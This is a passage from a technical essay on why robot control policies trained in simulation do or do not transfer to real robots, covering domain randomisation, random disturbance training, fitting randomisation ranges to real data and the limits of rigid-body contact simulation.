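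Randomising a parameter changes one or more of these terms. Write each as a default value, marked with a bar, plus a deviation, marked with a tilde, so that M = M̄ + M̃ and so on. The delivered torque becomes the commanded torque plus a deviation, τ_output = τ_input + τ̃_actuator. Keep the defaults on the left and move every deviation to the right:

M̄q̈ + C̄ + Ḡ + τ̄_contact = τ_input + τ_DR,

τ_DR = τ̃_actuator − (M̃q̈ + C̃ + G̃ + τ̃_contact).

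The left-hand side now describes the default robot, and the entire effect of randomisation is in τ_DR, an extra torque at the joints. (Cha and colleagues print the actuator term with the opposite sign, which doesn't follow from their earlier equations but doesn't affect the argument.)

Consider a single joint whose link has a default moment of inertia of 1 kg·m². In one episode the simulator draws 1.2 instead. The equation 1.2q̈ = τ is the same as q̈ = τ − 0.2q̈, so the heavier link moves exactly like the default link with an added torque of −0.2q̈. Extra damping likewise adds a torque proportional to speed, and extra weight adds one proportional to the sine of the angle from vertical. A weaker motor subtracts a fixed fraction of the command. If these are the parameters that vary, the added torque always has the form

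−a·q̈ − b·q̇ − c·sin q + k·τ_input.

The random draw sets the four numbers a, b, c and k in a formula that the programmers chose. Widening the ranges allows larger numbers but cannot add a new kind of term to the formula.

On this view, the difference between the real robot and the default simulator is also a torque function. Cha and colleagues conclude that domain randomisation can lead to successful transfer only if the simulator's parameters can produce this function. They give two reasons why the parameters may not be able to. First, many simulators don't let users change every parameter. Contact softness, for instance, often cannot change during training. Second, the simulator's equations may be too simple, and the three examples they give of this all come from inside a robot's joints.

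Stribeck friction is friction that falls as a lubricated joint starts to move. At rest, the surfaces press together and resist strongly. As speed rises, lubricant separates them and the resistance drops, until viscous drag makes it rise again. A common simulator model adds a constant friction to a drag proportional to speed. This sum can only stay level or rise with speed, so no values of the model's two coefficients reproduce the drop. The drop matters for slow, precise movements because a joint that needs more torque to start than to keep moving tends to stick and then jump.

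Gear hysteresis means that the torque in a gear depends on how the gear reached its present position. Cha and colleagues' humanoid, TOCABI, uses harmonic drives, which are compact gears in which a thin steel ring flexes as it turns. The torque follows one curve as such a gear twists and another as it untwists, so the same angle and speed can occur with two different torques. A formula that uses only the current angle, speed and acceleration gives one torque for each combination, so it cannot reproduce hysteresis.

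Cogging is a ripple in a motor's torque that depends on the angle of its rotor. The permanent magnets are drawn towards the iron teeth around them, so the motor resists turning at some angles and helps at others. The effect averages out over a full turn and may hardly show in a fast movement, but it can disturb a joint that has to hold still or move very slowly. TOCABI's gears have a ratio of 100 to 1, so a ripple of 0.02 newton metres at the motor would become about 2 newton metres at the joint. Mass, damping and constant friction do not vary with the rotor's angle in this way.

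Whether an error is structural depends on the simulator. For example, if engineers add cogging to the equations as a sine wave with random amplitude and phase, the error becomes parametric and randomisation can cover it.

A policy can transfer successfully even when no parameter setting reproduces the real system. Cha and colleagues' own policies with ordinary domain randomisation walked on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor, although TOCABI's joints presumably have effects that the simulator left out. Peng and colleagues' arm also coped with a bag of crisps. The guarantee of transfer applies only when some parameter setting reproduces the real system. Otherwise, success depends on the particular effect and policy.

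### Two lost millimetres

A small invented example shows how a policy can pass every simulated test and fail on every real machine. A motor has to move a tool to a target with a tolerance of 1 mm. At each step, the policy measures the remaining error e and commands a movement of 0.8e. The simulated motor moves by f times the command, and training varies the gain f between 0.5 and 1.2 because nobody knows how strong the real motor is. After one step, the error is

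e′ = (1 − 0.8f)e.

The factor in brackets lies between 0.04 and 0.6 for every f in the range, so the error always shrinks. Starting 20 mm away, even the weakest simulated motor is within 0.13 mm of the target after ten steps.

The real motor loses the first 2 mm of each command, perhaps because friction holds it until the command is large enough. For a command u above 2 mm it moves by f(u − 2), and for smaller commands it doesn't move. The error now follows

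e′ − 2.5 = (1 − 0.8f)(e − 2.5)

as long as the command exceeds 2 mm. It shrinks towards 2.5 mm instead of zero, because 0.8 × 2.5 is exactly the 2 mm that the motor loses.

| Step | Simulated, f = 0.5 | Simulated, f = 1.2 | Real, f = 0.5 | Real, f = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 mm | 20 mm | 20 mm | 20 mm |
| 1 | 12.00 | 0.80 | 13.00 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 7.20 | 0.03 | 8.80 | 2.53 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 0.00 | 3.86 | 2.50 |
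| 10 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 2.61 | 2.50 |

The gain determines how quickly the tool reaches 2.5 mm, but not where it stops. All real motors miss the tolerance, even those whose gain is in the middle of the training range. An engineer could run a million simulated tests with different gains and see no failure.

A simulated motor can match the real one at any single command if its gain is set for that command, but no single gain works for all commands. With a gain of 1, the real motor moves 14 mm when commanded to move 16 mm, exactly as a simulated motor with a gain of 0.875 would. A 4 mm command produces 2 mm of movement, which matches a gain of 0.5. The matching gain falls to 0.2 at 2.5 mm and to zero at 2 mm.

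Comparing simulated worlds does not expose the problem, because they agree fairly closely with one another even though all of them are wrong. Near the stopping point, a command of about 2 mm moves the simulated motors between 1.0 and 2.4 mm, with a mean of 1.7 mm and a standard deviation of about 0.4 mm. The real motor does not move, so the simulations are off by 1.7 mm on average.

Their disagreement is greatest at the start, when the command is 16 mm and the standard deviation is about 3.2 mm. A penalty on disagreement, like the one As and colleagues use, would therefore encourage smaller commands. If the policy commanded 0.4e instead of 0.8e, the tool would stop 5 mm from the target. That may well be safe, but it leaves the tool further from where it should be.

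### Fitting the ranges to real data

Recording the real robot's response to small commands would reveal the lost motion. Several methods use real-robot data to set the randomisation ranges. In *DROPO* (2022), Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki set the simulator to a state recorded on the real robot and repeat the recorded command with many parameter values drawn from the current distribution. They then calculate how probable the real next state is, given the spread of simulated ones. An optimiser adjusts the mean and spread of every parameter to make the whole recording as probable as possible.

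Tiboni and colleagues used the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learns to jump forward, to test what happens when the simulator is wrong. A second simulation with known masses stood in for reality. In the training simulator, they fixed the torso mass 1 kg too low, so the fitting methods could adjust only the other three masses. They compared DROPO with two earlier methods. DROID minimises the squared difference between simulated and recorded motion, and BayesSim trains a neural network on simulated recordings to infer the parameters behind a real recording. The table gives the fitted means and standard deviations.

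| | Second link (kg) | Third link (kg) | Fourth link (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 3.93 | 2.71 | 5.09 |
| DROPO, torso correct | 3.93 ± 0.00 | 2.71 ± 0.00 | 5.09 ± 0.00 |
| DROPO, torso 1 kg too light | 4.71 ± 0.67 | 3.18 ± 0.21 | 4.39 ± 0.83 |
| DROID, torso 1 kg too light | 4.02 ± 0.00 | 3.59 ± 0.00 | 4.85 ± 0.00 |
| BayesSim, torso 1 kg too light | 3.49 ± 1.58 | 2.90 ± 1.47 | 4.60 ± 1.54 |

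DROPO recovered the masses almost exactly when the simulator had the correct torso. With the wrong torso, no single set of masses could reproduce the recording, so DROPO moved the means and widened the spreads. Policies trained on these distributions did almost as well in the correct simulator as policies trained there. DROID again settled on single values, and its policies performed much worse. BayesSim's very wide ranges produced policies that could hop but moved forward slowly. Some ranges that Tiboni and colleagues picked at random also worked well.

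The paper calls the wrong torso mass an unmodelled phenomenon, but it is an error in a parameter that was deliberately left out of the fit. The simulator had the right equations, and correcting that one number would have removed the mismatch. The other masses also produce much the same kinds of torque as the missing kilogram, so they are good substitutes for it. The experiment shows that some parameters can compensate for an error in another, but it is weaker evidence that they can compensate for effects such as hysteresis.

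BayesSim has particular difficulty with physical effects missing from the simulator, because its network learns from simulated recordings, each made with one set of parameters. If no set of parameters could have produced a recording, it is unlike anything in the training data, and the network's estimate may be meaningless. In a real test, a Franka arm pushed a box with steel bolts on one side and bubble wrap on the other. One version of BayesSim estimated the centre of mass to be more than 20 cm from the middle in each direction, far outside the box. Another sometimes predicted a negative mass.

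DROPO did best in that test, with policies that pushed the box to as little as 2 cm from the target. But its ranges hardly widened. It estimated the mass as 1.065 kg with a standard deviation of about 0.1 g, and one coordinate of the centre of mass ended at the limit of the permitted range. The true value may lie beyond that limit, or the fitted value may compensate for something else. The recording, about 13 seconds of one person guiding the arm, is not enough to tell which.

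A setting called ε helps explain the narrow ranges. It sets how much of the difference between simulation and recording DROPO treats as measurement noise. If ε is zero, DROPO fits every discrepancy by varying the parameters, and the ranges can become too wide. If ε is large, the discrepancies count as noise and the ranges shrink to single values. The engineer's choice of ε therefore partly determines whether a missing effect widens the ranges or is treated as noise. Tiboni and colleagues recommend raising ε until the simulated motion stops getting closer to the recording.

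In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) prove that, with enough data, a distribution fitted in this way converges to the true parameters and its spread shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that some parameter setting reproduces the real system and that every recorded transition has a positive probability under the simulator. The motor that loses 2 mm violates both assumptions. When commanded to move 2 mm, it stays still, while every simulated motor moves at least 1 mm.

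Together with the Hopper experiment, this suggests checking whether the spread stays wide as data accumulate. If it does, either the parameters really vary between recordings or the simulator lacks something. A narrow spread is less informative, because a large ε produces one whether or not the equations are right.

Compensation can also improve a policy without solving its problem. Suppose a fit to data from the real motor lowered the range of f from 0.5–1.2 to 0.2–0.9, because small commands make the motor look weak. Consider policies that command a fixed multiple of the error. For the old range, a multiple of about 1.1 gives the smallest average squared error after one step, and the motor may then stop anywhere within 1.8 mm of the target. For the new range, the best multiple is about 1.6, which reduces that distance to 1.25 mm. The stronger command improves the policy even though the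 simulator models the wrong cause, but it still doesn't guarantee the 1 mm tolerance.

Whether fitting a simulator to a recording exposes a missing effect also depends on what the recording contains. Tiboni and colleagues point out that nobody can infer an object's friction from a demonstration in which the object never moves. Similarly, if the recording contains only commands near 16 mm, a motor with lost motion and a gain of 1 looks like a simulated motor with no lost motion and a gain of about 0.875, so the simulator can match the recording without modelling the lost motion. Engineers who suspect lost motion will record small commands, but they have no reason to collect the data that would reveal a failure mode they haven't conceived of.

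A policy with memory could solve the motor problem by adding up its past errors and increasing the command until the tool moved. In the original simulator, a command proportional to the error already reaches the target, so adding up errors brings no extra reward and tends to cause overshoot. But if each simulated episode added a random constant offset to the motor's commands, a proportional policy would stop short in simulation too, and training would reward the policy for adding up its errors. An engineer could add such offsets without knowing about lost motion.

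## When random disturbances protect against effects nobody modelled

A policy trained with such offsets can bring the real tool within tolerance, even though no simulated motor has lost motion. Suppose each episode's offset is a constant push between −2 and 2 mm, and training produces a policy that commands 0.8e plus 0.1 times the sum of its errors so far. The table compares this policy with one that commands only 0.8e, on a real motor with a gain of 0.85 and the same 2 mm of lost motion.

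| Step | Command 0.8e | Command 0.8e plus 0.1 × accumulated error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 mm | 20 mm |
| 1 | 8.1 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3.1 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 2.7 | −0.7 |
| 5 | 2.6 | −0.8 |

The second policy works because a push of −2 mm has the same effect as lost motion while the tool moves towards the target. The real motor and a simulated motor with that push both move by f(u − 2). They differ when the tool has to reverse, because lost motion resists movement in both directions, while a constant push always acts in the same one. The real tool therefore sits 0.8 mm beyond the target for about 50 steps, until the accumulated error has changed sign and grown large enough to move it back. With the weakest motor, f = 0.5, the tool first stops 2 mm too far and needs 35 steps to come within tolerance.

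### Jakobi's hypothesis

Nick Jakobi turned this kind of protection into a general method. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) starts from the observation that a simulator has to be accurate only about the things a policy relies on. The base set is his term for the interactions between robot and surroundings that the designer chooses to model. Implementation aspects are all the other features of the simulator that a policy could come to depend on but that have no counterpart in reality. For example, a designer may know only that a sensor returns something between 0 and 13 when it faces a wall. The program still has to return particular numbers, and the pattern of those numbers is an implementation aspect.

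A policy is base-set exclusive if it depends on the base set and nothing else in the simulator. It is base-set robust if it still works when the real interactions differ somewhat from the simulated ones. Jakobi's method for producing policies with both properties has three steps.

1. Choose a base set that is sufficient for the task, and simulate it.
2. Vary every implementation aspect so much from trial to trial that a policy relying on it cannot score well consistently.
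3. Vary the base set too, enough to cover its inaccuracies but not so much that no good policy emerges.

He hypothesises that a policy that reliably scores well in such a simulator will transfer to reality, however inaccurate or incomplete the simulator is.

The variation has to occur between trials because a policy can learn to use a disturbance that is always there. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey had seen this two years earlier in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, when they evolved policies with no sensor and motor noise, with realistic noise, and with twice the realistic amount. One policy from the noisiest simulator drove towards a lamp using a light sensor on each side. When the robot faced the lamp, both signals were slightly too weak to turn the wheels, but the simulated noise regularly lifted them over the threshold. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side, approached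 the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the wall.

Each policy received a score out of 10 for how closely its real behaviour matched its simulated behaviour. In the lamp task, the average was 5.6 without noise, 7.8 with realistic noise and 5.4 with double noise. The scores are subjective and come from only five evolutionary runs per noise level, but the jittering robot shows clearly enough that extra noise can do harm.

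### Two robots and a very crude simulator

Jakobi's first test used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors. It had to drive up a corridor, detect which side a lamp shone from, and turn to that side at a T-junction. His simulator, about 300 lines of code, used two separate straight corridors in place of the T-junction. When the simulated robot reached the end of the first, the program rotated it 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of the second.

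The simulation now had a wall behind the robot where a real T-junction has an opening. Jakobi treated that stretch of wall as an implementation aspect. The sensors facing it returned their maximum in some trials and low or random values in others, so only policies that ignored those readings scored well every time. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly copies and mutates the best-scoring networks, produced such a policy in about four hours. The real robot turned the right way in all 60 trials. Twenty of them were in a corridor 11 cm wide, although the simulated corridors were all 13 to 23 cm wide.

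In the second, harder test, a robot hanging from an overhead frame had to use its camera to find a white triangle on a black wall and ignore a white square. Earlier researchers had evolved policies for this task on the real robot. Those policies worked about 80% of the time in steady light but failed completely when lamps above the arena flashed at different frequencies.

Jakobi used a simulator to train a robot policy to reach a triangle, but did not model the flashing lamps used in the real trials. On a brightness scale from 0 to 15, the simulator gave points on a black wall readings from 0 to 13 and points on a white shape readings of 14 or 15. How the readings varied within those limits changed from trial to trial, and readings from the floor and ceiling could be anything. Under the flashing lamps, the policy reached the triangle in 195 of 200 real trials.

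The frame also had loose drive belts, so some rapid commands had no effect, a form of lost motion. Jakobi left the belts out of his equations. He varied the robot's momentum and added a random constant offset to its wheel speeds in each trial, much like the pushes in the motor example.

These results are impressive for a simulator that was wrong about so much, but they do not support the hypothesis in its widest form. A policy that ignores everything outside the base set is well protected against implementation aspects, which exist in the simulator but not in the world. An unconceived failure mode is an effect in the world that the simulator lacks. The policy is protected against it only if the base set remains accurate when that effect is present, or close enough for the variation in step 3 to cover the difference.

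The flashing lamps met that condition because a white shape almost always stayed brighter than a black wall. One of the five failures occurred when Jakobi blocked the light while polishing the rails. A loose carpet that caught the Khepera's wheels would not meet the condition, because how the robot moves in response to its motors belongs to the base set.

The designer therefore still has to know which few facts the task depends on, and those facts have to hold wherever the robot works. Jakobi knew about the lamps, the loose belts and a warped mirror in front of the camera, and chose his variation to suit them. He also warns that implementation aspects can be hard to spot, and that a designer who leaves out too much may end up with a base set too small for the task.

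A policy's failure to transfer would not easily refute the hypothesis either, because a defender can say that the base set was insufficient or the variation too small. Jakobi's March 1997 preprint described transfer as guaranteed, but the published paper says its guidelines cannot guarantee success every time.

### Forces without a cause

Random disturbance injection is related to Jakobi's method but simpler. The version that Valassakis and colleagues tested keeps every physical parameter fixed and adds random forces to the simulator's equations of motion, alongside the motor torques. At every time step, the simulator draws a new zero-mean force for each joint and each direction in which an object can move. These forces push the robot and the object into states they would not otherwise reach, and the policy learns to recover from them.

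To train with random forces, an engineer has to choose only 7 to 13 force ranges, depending on the task, far fewer than the number of parameters that ordinary randomisation needed. On the real arm, random forces worked at least as well as randomised parameters. Valassakis and colleagues allowed each method at most two rounds of adjustment after real tests, so more careful tuning might have favoured parameter randomisation. Still, the result casts doubt on the view that a policy transfers only because its training worlds resemble the real one.

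Both methods may also have mattered less than their users believed. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (Xie, Da and colleagues, 2020) trained walking policies for the four-legged Laikago robot without randomising its dynamics. The policies transferred to the real robot without further adaptation, although earlier work with the same robot model had suggested that randomisation was necessary. A successful transfer is therefore weak evidence that randomisation caused it, unless somebody also tested a policy trained the same way without randomisation.

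A policy does not learn to overcome lost motion from forces that change at every step. If each push is independent of the last, past errors carry almost no information about the next one, so the policy earns no reward for accumulating them. The constant pushes worked because they lasted for a whole episode, long enough for the policy to work out how strong they were and benefit from knowing it.

### What memory adds

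The accumulated error is a memory consisting of a single number. When the tool comes to rest against a constant push, 0.1 times that number equals the push, so the policy has in effect measured the push. A recurrent neural network does something similar with hundreds of numbers, which it updates at every step from their previous values and the latest observation. Training determines what these numbers record.

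A network that memorised a separate behaviour for each training world would have no behaviour for a new one. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* that a network with limited capacity cannot memorise a sufficiently varied set of worlds, so it has to learn a general procedure for working out how the current world behaves. They call this emergent meta-learning. Such a procedure might also work in a world that the simulator could never have produced.

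OpenAI used about 13,000 years of simulated experience to train a policy for a five-fingered hand from the Shadow Robot Company. The randomisation ranges widened automatically as the policy improved. Some of the training disturbances came from neural networks with random weights, which the team included "to capture any remaining unmodeled physical effects".

The table gives each policy's average number of successes on an easier task, in which the hand turned a block to one orientation after another until it dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 successes. Each policy had 500 simulated trials and ten real ones.

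| Policy | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Ranges widened automatically, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Ranges widened automatically, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies did almost equally well in simulation, but on the real hand the second completed about five times as many turns. Its wider ranges had protected it against something the simulated test did not reveal, though it is less clear what. Akkaya and colleagues attribute the first policy's failure to hand-chosen ranges that nobody had adjusted after the hardware changed, so some of the errors may have been ordinary parametric ones.

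In ten attempts at a fully scrambled Rubik's cube, the best policy completed all the required moves twice and at least half of them six times. The team also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together and pushed at the hand and the cube with various objects, including a stuffed giraffe. Training had included none of this. The hand could still flip and turn the cube, though less well. These were demonstrations without success rates, so they don't show how often the policy could cope with such interference.

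The glove and the tied fingers are good evidence against a simple version of the claim that a policy can handle only what its simulator contains. Like the training disturbances, though, they make the fingers respond to commands differently from usual, and the policy has to notice the difference and correct its movements.

Some simulator errors were too important to leave to random disturbances. In an earlier version, the last two joints of each finger bent by roughly equal amounts, whereas in the real hand the nearer joint bends first. Akkaya and colleagues added tendons and pulleys to the model to reproduce the real motion, recalibrated it, and found that performance improved significantly. They also wrote their own model of backlash, the slack that causes lost motion when a mechanism reverses, and randomised its parameters.

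One policy was also not robust to every change in the robot. The policy, from OpenAI's earlier work on the same block task, had averaged 18.8 successes, but it averaged 4.0 when the team reran it on the modified hand.

### Random torque functions on a humanoid

Cha and colleagues showed that ordinary randomisation amounts to adding a joint torque whose formula the simulator fixes. They replace that formula with a neural network whose weights they draw at random at the start of each simulated episode and never train. At every step, the network takes in the robot's state, including joint angles, speeds and foot contacts, and outputs a torque of up to 50 newton metres for each joint and a force of up to 80 newtons on the body. Each episode therefore has its own rule relating the robot's state to these added forces and torques, and the rule stays the same until the episode ends.

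The network has no constant terms, so it outputs zero when all its inputs are zero. This design assumes that the simulator and reality differ least when the robot is at rest in its default pose. Half of the 4,096 simulated robots receive no disturbance, because the policies failed to learn to walk properly when all of them were disturbed.

The comparison covered three policies for TOCABI, which is 180 cm tall and weighs about 100 kg. The first trained with randomised friction, masses, damping, motor strength and sensor noise, plus occasional shoves. The second trained with random forces and randomised motor strength, and the third trained with the random networks. All three had memory and trained with random delays of up to 10 milliseconds.

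The table gives results from simulated tests. Speeds are averages with the robot commanded to walk at 0.8 metres per second, and success rates come from 2,048 walks.

| Test | Randomised parameters | Random forces | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default joints | 0.42 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.83 m/s |
| Joint damping and friction at their maximum | 0.17 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.72 m/s |
| Springs added to the joints | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
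| Soft, rough ground and altered feet | all fell within 6 s | 0.31 m/s | 0.47 m/s |
| Parameters varied as in the first policy's training | 94.1% | 82.3% | 99.7% |
| Ranges 10% wider, with more varied friction | 89.5% | 77.9% | 98.4% |

None of the training simulators included the springs, and no setting of mass, friction or damping could have imitated them. The third policy was slow with springs but kept walking. It also did best when masses and friction varied, although it had been trained with both fixed.

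The parameter-trained policy may be an unfairly weak baseline. Its average speed with default joints was 0.38 metres per second below the command, yet Cha and colleagues report a root-mean-square error of only 0.20 for a test with the same command and default settings. The two results are hard to reconcile because a root-mean-square error cannot be smaller than the average shortfall. Cha and colleagues switched off the random forces for the test that produced the 82.3% result, and they suspect that the policy did worse because training and testing differed, as the light-seeking robot had in 1995.

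On the real robot, all three kinds of policy crossed the laboratory floor about equally well. They differed when Cha and colleagues fitted TOCABI with altered feet that each weighed an extra 3 kg, mounted additional batteries on its body and had it walk over a gym mat 6 cm thick. The team tested three separately trained policies of each kind. All three trained with randomised parameters fell. Some of those trained with random forces got across, while others fell or veered badly to one side. All three trained with random networks succeeded.

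The mat was only 2 metres long, which a robot crosses in five seconds at the commanded speed, and the experiment used just three policies per method. This is still the best evidence here that training can prepare a robot for contact and joint effects that its simulator does not model.

The third policy may have encountered forces similar to the springs during training. Joint angles are among the network's inputs, and near the default pose a small network of this kind is almost linear. Many random draws therefore contain torques that grow as a joint moves away from that pose, as a spring's torque does. However, the test springs were stronger than anything in training, since they exceed 50 newton metres once a joint has turned by about 11 degrees. That may be one reason the policy reached less than half the commanded speed.

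A random network that takes only the current state and the last command as input cannot fully reproduce gear hysteresis, because hysteresis depends on how the joint reached that state.

### A harder push on a jammed part

Training with random disturbances can protect a robot against an unmodelled effect, even one entirely new to the policy, if coping with it takes a response the policy learned from the disturbances. Lost motion and constant pushes, for example, both required a larger command. Policies that had recovered from thousands of random torques also recovered when a soft mat moved a foot in unexpected ways.

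This condition explains the successes better than the idea that one of the simulations matched the real world, but it is hard to use in advance. To check it for a particular effect, an engineer has to know what response the effect requires, and nobody knows that for a failure mode nobody has thought of. Adding many different disturbances makes a useful response more likely, but nobody can say by how much.

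Suppose the motor from the earlier example now slides a part into a slot. The part tilts slightly and catches on the edge, 5 mm short of the target. The correct response is to withdraw it, straighten it and try again. Instead, the policy that coped well with lost motion adds 0.1 times the 5 mm error to its command at every step. After 20 steps the command has grown by 10 mm, and the motor is pressing harder and harder on a part that cannot move forward.

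A recurrent network could make the same mistake. A tool that does not respond looks like one being pushed back hard, and the network's memory would record it that way. Training with a wider range of pushes would only make the policy more likely to use force, because in every simulated episode a tool that stopped short had needed a larger command.

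## Contact among several bodies

Pushing harder cannot free the jammed part because friction grows with the force that presses two surfaces together. A simulator that models the part and the slot as solid objects will produce such jams, and a policy trained in it can learn to back off. Whether the learned behaviour works in the real slot depends on how accurately the simulator computes contact. Aljalbout and colleagues count inaccurate contact simulation among the key causes of the reality gap.

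### Three laws and a solver

Most robot simulators treat objects as rigid bodies that touch at points. At every time step, the simulator calculates how each body would move if nothing touched it, finds where bodies meet, and calculates contact forces that correct the motion. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) sets out three laws that these forces should obey. For each contact, N is the force that pushes the bodies apart, F is the friction along the surface, and s is the speed at which the surfaces separate.

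- The Signorini condition requires N ≥ 0, s ≥ 0 and N·s = 0. Bodies in contact can't move into each other, a contact can push but not pull, and the force vanishes once the bodies separate.
- Coulomb's law requires |F| ≤ μN, where μ is the friction coefficient.
- The maximum dissipation principle requires friction to point directly against the sliding and to have its full size, μN.

Suppose a 1 kg block rests on a table with a friction coefficient of μ = 0.4, and the simulation uses a time step of one millisecond. Without the table, gravity would give the block a downward speed of 9.8 mm/s in one step. The table cancels that speed with an upward force of 9.8 newtons, so friction can reach 3.9 newtons. If a robot pulls sideways with 3 newtons, friction cancels the pull and the block stays still. If it pulls with 5 newtons, a net force of 1.1 newtons remains and the block gains 1.1 mm/s per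 step.

Coulomb's law of friction also explains the jam. When a robot presses a part against a surface at an angle θ from the perpendicular, the sideways force is tan θ times the perpendicular force. Friction can match the sideways force whenever tan θ is at most μ, the coefficient of friction, however hard the robot pushes. With μ = 0.4, the part sticks at any angle up to about 22°.

The solver is the part of the simulator that finds these forces. The right friction formula depends on whether a contact sticks or slides, but that depends on the forces themselves. For one block, the solver can try each case. With several contacts, each force changes the motion at the others, and the three laws together form a problem that standard optimisation methods cannot reliably solve. Simulators therefore change the problem. The table gives the four versions that Le Lidec and colleagues compared.

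| Version of the problem | Simulators | What it changes | Effect on a sliding cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ODE, Bullet, DART, PhysX | Friction limit has corners instead of being equal in all directions | Drifts sideways |
| Convex | MuJoCo, Drake | Contact force can act while surfaces separate | Hovers slightly and bounces |
| RaiSim's own | RaiSim | Friction need not point directly against the sliding | Slides too fast |
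| All three laws | Some research simulators | Nothing | Close to the exact answer |

The solvers for the last version are not guaranteed to find an answer, and the simplest one sometimes ran out of iterations in the tests.

The errors can be small. In the convex version, the gap under a sliding object is the time step times μ times the sliding speed. With a step of one millisecond, μ = 0.5 and a speed of 0.2 m/s, the gap is a tenth of a millimetre. Le Lidec and colleagues say roboticists still disagree about whether this matters in practice. It probably doesn't matter for a box on a shelf, but it might for a peg with a tenth of a millimetre of clearance.

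Many simulators also save time by handling contacts separately. They correct the force at one contact, move on to the next, and repeat the cycle until the forces settle or time runs out. This works poorly when contacts strongly affect one another. When Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a 1,000 kg cube resting on a 1 g cube, the methods that handle contacts separately failed to find valid forces, while several that treat all contacts together succeeded. Household robots will not encounter such a large mass ratio, but accuracy also suffered at smaller ones.

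Softening is another common simplification. The simulator lets bodies sink into each other slightly and pushes them apart as a spring would. This can be physically reasonable, since real materials give a little, but Le Lidec and colleagues describe MuJoCo's version as a numerical trick that makes the equations easier to solve. MuJoCo also softens friction, so a foot that should stay still moves slightly.

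Domain randomisation can vary the friction coefficient μ, the masses and shapes of the bodies, how much they bounce and, in many simulators, the stiffness and damping of the contacts. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) reports that engineers rarely randomise any contact parameter except friction. The solver fixes other aspects of contact, whatever the parameter values. A friction limit with corners keeps them at every value of μ, and a simulator that allows contact only at points does so in every episode. Training in several simulators could vary the solver, but most simulators assume rigid bodies.

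The choice of solver matters more when more contacts slide. Le Lidec and colleagues ran the same walking controller for a four-legged robot with different solvers. On flat ground with μ = 0.9, where the feet mostly stuck, the solver hardly affected the robot's speed. On slippery ground (μ = 0.3) with bumps of about 10 cm, the speeds soon differed. The test compared simulators only with one another, so it doesn't show which was closest to a real robot. But the flat-ground result may help explain why so many walking policies transfer from simulators with crude contact models.

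### A billion combinations, most of them impossible

When objects on a table move only in a vertical plane, each contact can separate, stick, slip left or slip right. Two contacts therefore have 4² = 16 combinations, including one in which both stick. *Lyapunov stability of a rigid body with two frictional contacts* (2016) shows that a single rigid body can generally move in only nine of the other 15. If one contact sticks, the body can only pivot about it, so the other cannot slip along its surface, which excludes four combinations. Rigidity excludes another two. On a flat floor, for instance, a block cannot slip left at one end and right at the other.

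Five objects on a table form ten pairs with one another and five with the table. If each pair touches at no more than one point, there are up to 15 contacts and at most 4¹⁵ (1,073,741,824) combinations of contact states. Many are impossible, since five objects in a row cannot all touch each other, and rigidity excludes many more. *Passive Static Equilibrium with Frictional Contacts and Application to Grasp Stability Analysis* (2018) makes the same point about a grasped object. A simple count gives three states of sticking or slipping for each contact, but a rigid object's movement at one contact constrains its movement at all the others.

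For a single object in three dimensions, the upper limit on the number of combinations in *Contact Mode Guided Motion Planning for Quasidynamic Dexterous Manipulation in 3D* (2021) grows as Nᵈ, where N is the number of contacts and d is the number of independent ways the object can move, at most six. Doubling the contacts therefore multiplies this limit by at most 64, whereas it would square 4ᴺ. In practice, the paper usually finds between 50 and 400 combinations per object, few enough for a planning program to list. Additional loose objects add ways to move as well as contacts, so the number of combinations rises much faster in a pile than on one object.

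A policy can succeed without training on every combination of contacts, because many call for the same action. But the response to a push changes abruptly between combinations. A slightly heavier box moves slightly less, and a network can interpolate between the two cases. A box that has just wedged against its neighbour, however, may not move at all, or may take the neighbour with it. An engineer who randomises positions and friction does not choose the contact combinations directly, and cannot easily tell which important ones never came up.

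### Several outcomes from the same laws

Sometimes the laws of contact do not determine what happens. The least troublesome case is a block resting on four corners, where many distributions of load and friction forces produce exactly the same motion. Le Lidec and colleagues found that solvers that handle contacts separately often add forces that stretch or squeeze the block without moving it. These forces would not change a camera image, but they would make a simulated force sensor report values that a real sensor would not.

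The motion can also be undetermined. *Lyapunov stability of a rigid body with two frictional contacts* describes cases in which several combinations of sticking and slipping satisfy all the equations, and others in which none does. Modelling the contacts as soft rather than rigid can sometimes determine the motion. With one contact, the result does not depend on how stiff and how damped the modelled surfaces are, but with two it can, according to *Transitions and singularities during slip motion of rigid bodies* (2017). Acosta and colleagues note that roboticists often choose the stiffness to make the simulation fast.

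Nearly simultaneous impacts cause a similar problem. In *Set-Valued Rigid Body Dynamics for Simultaneous Frictional Impact*, Halm and Posa (2021) describe three physically reasonable outcomes for a phone that falls flat and lands on two corners. If both corners hit together, the phone may come to rest. If the left corner hits first and friction holds it, the phone turns, strikes the ground with its right corner and pivots on that corner while the left one lifts off. If the right corner hits first, the motion is mirrored.

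Conservation of momentum and energy does not determine the outcome in such cases either. Suppose a ball rolls at speed v into two identical balls that touch each other at rest, and no energy is lost. If the impacts happen one after the other, the last ball leaves at speed v and the other two stop. If the two resting balls instead move off together as one body, they leave at 2v/3 and the first ball bounces back at v/3. Both outcomes conserve momentum and energy. In the second, as fractions of the initial totals, the momentum is −1/3 + 2 × 2/3 = 1 and the energy is 1/9 + 2 × 4/9 = 1.

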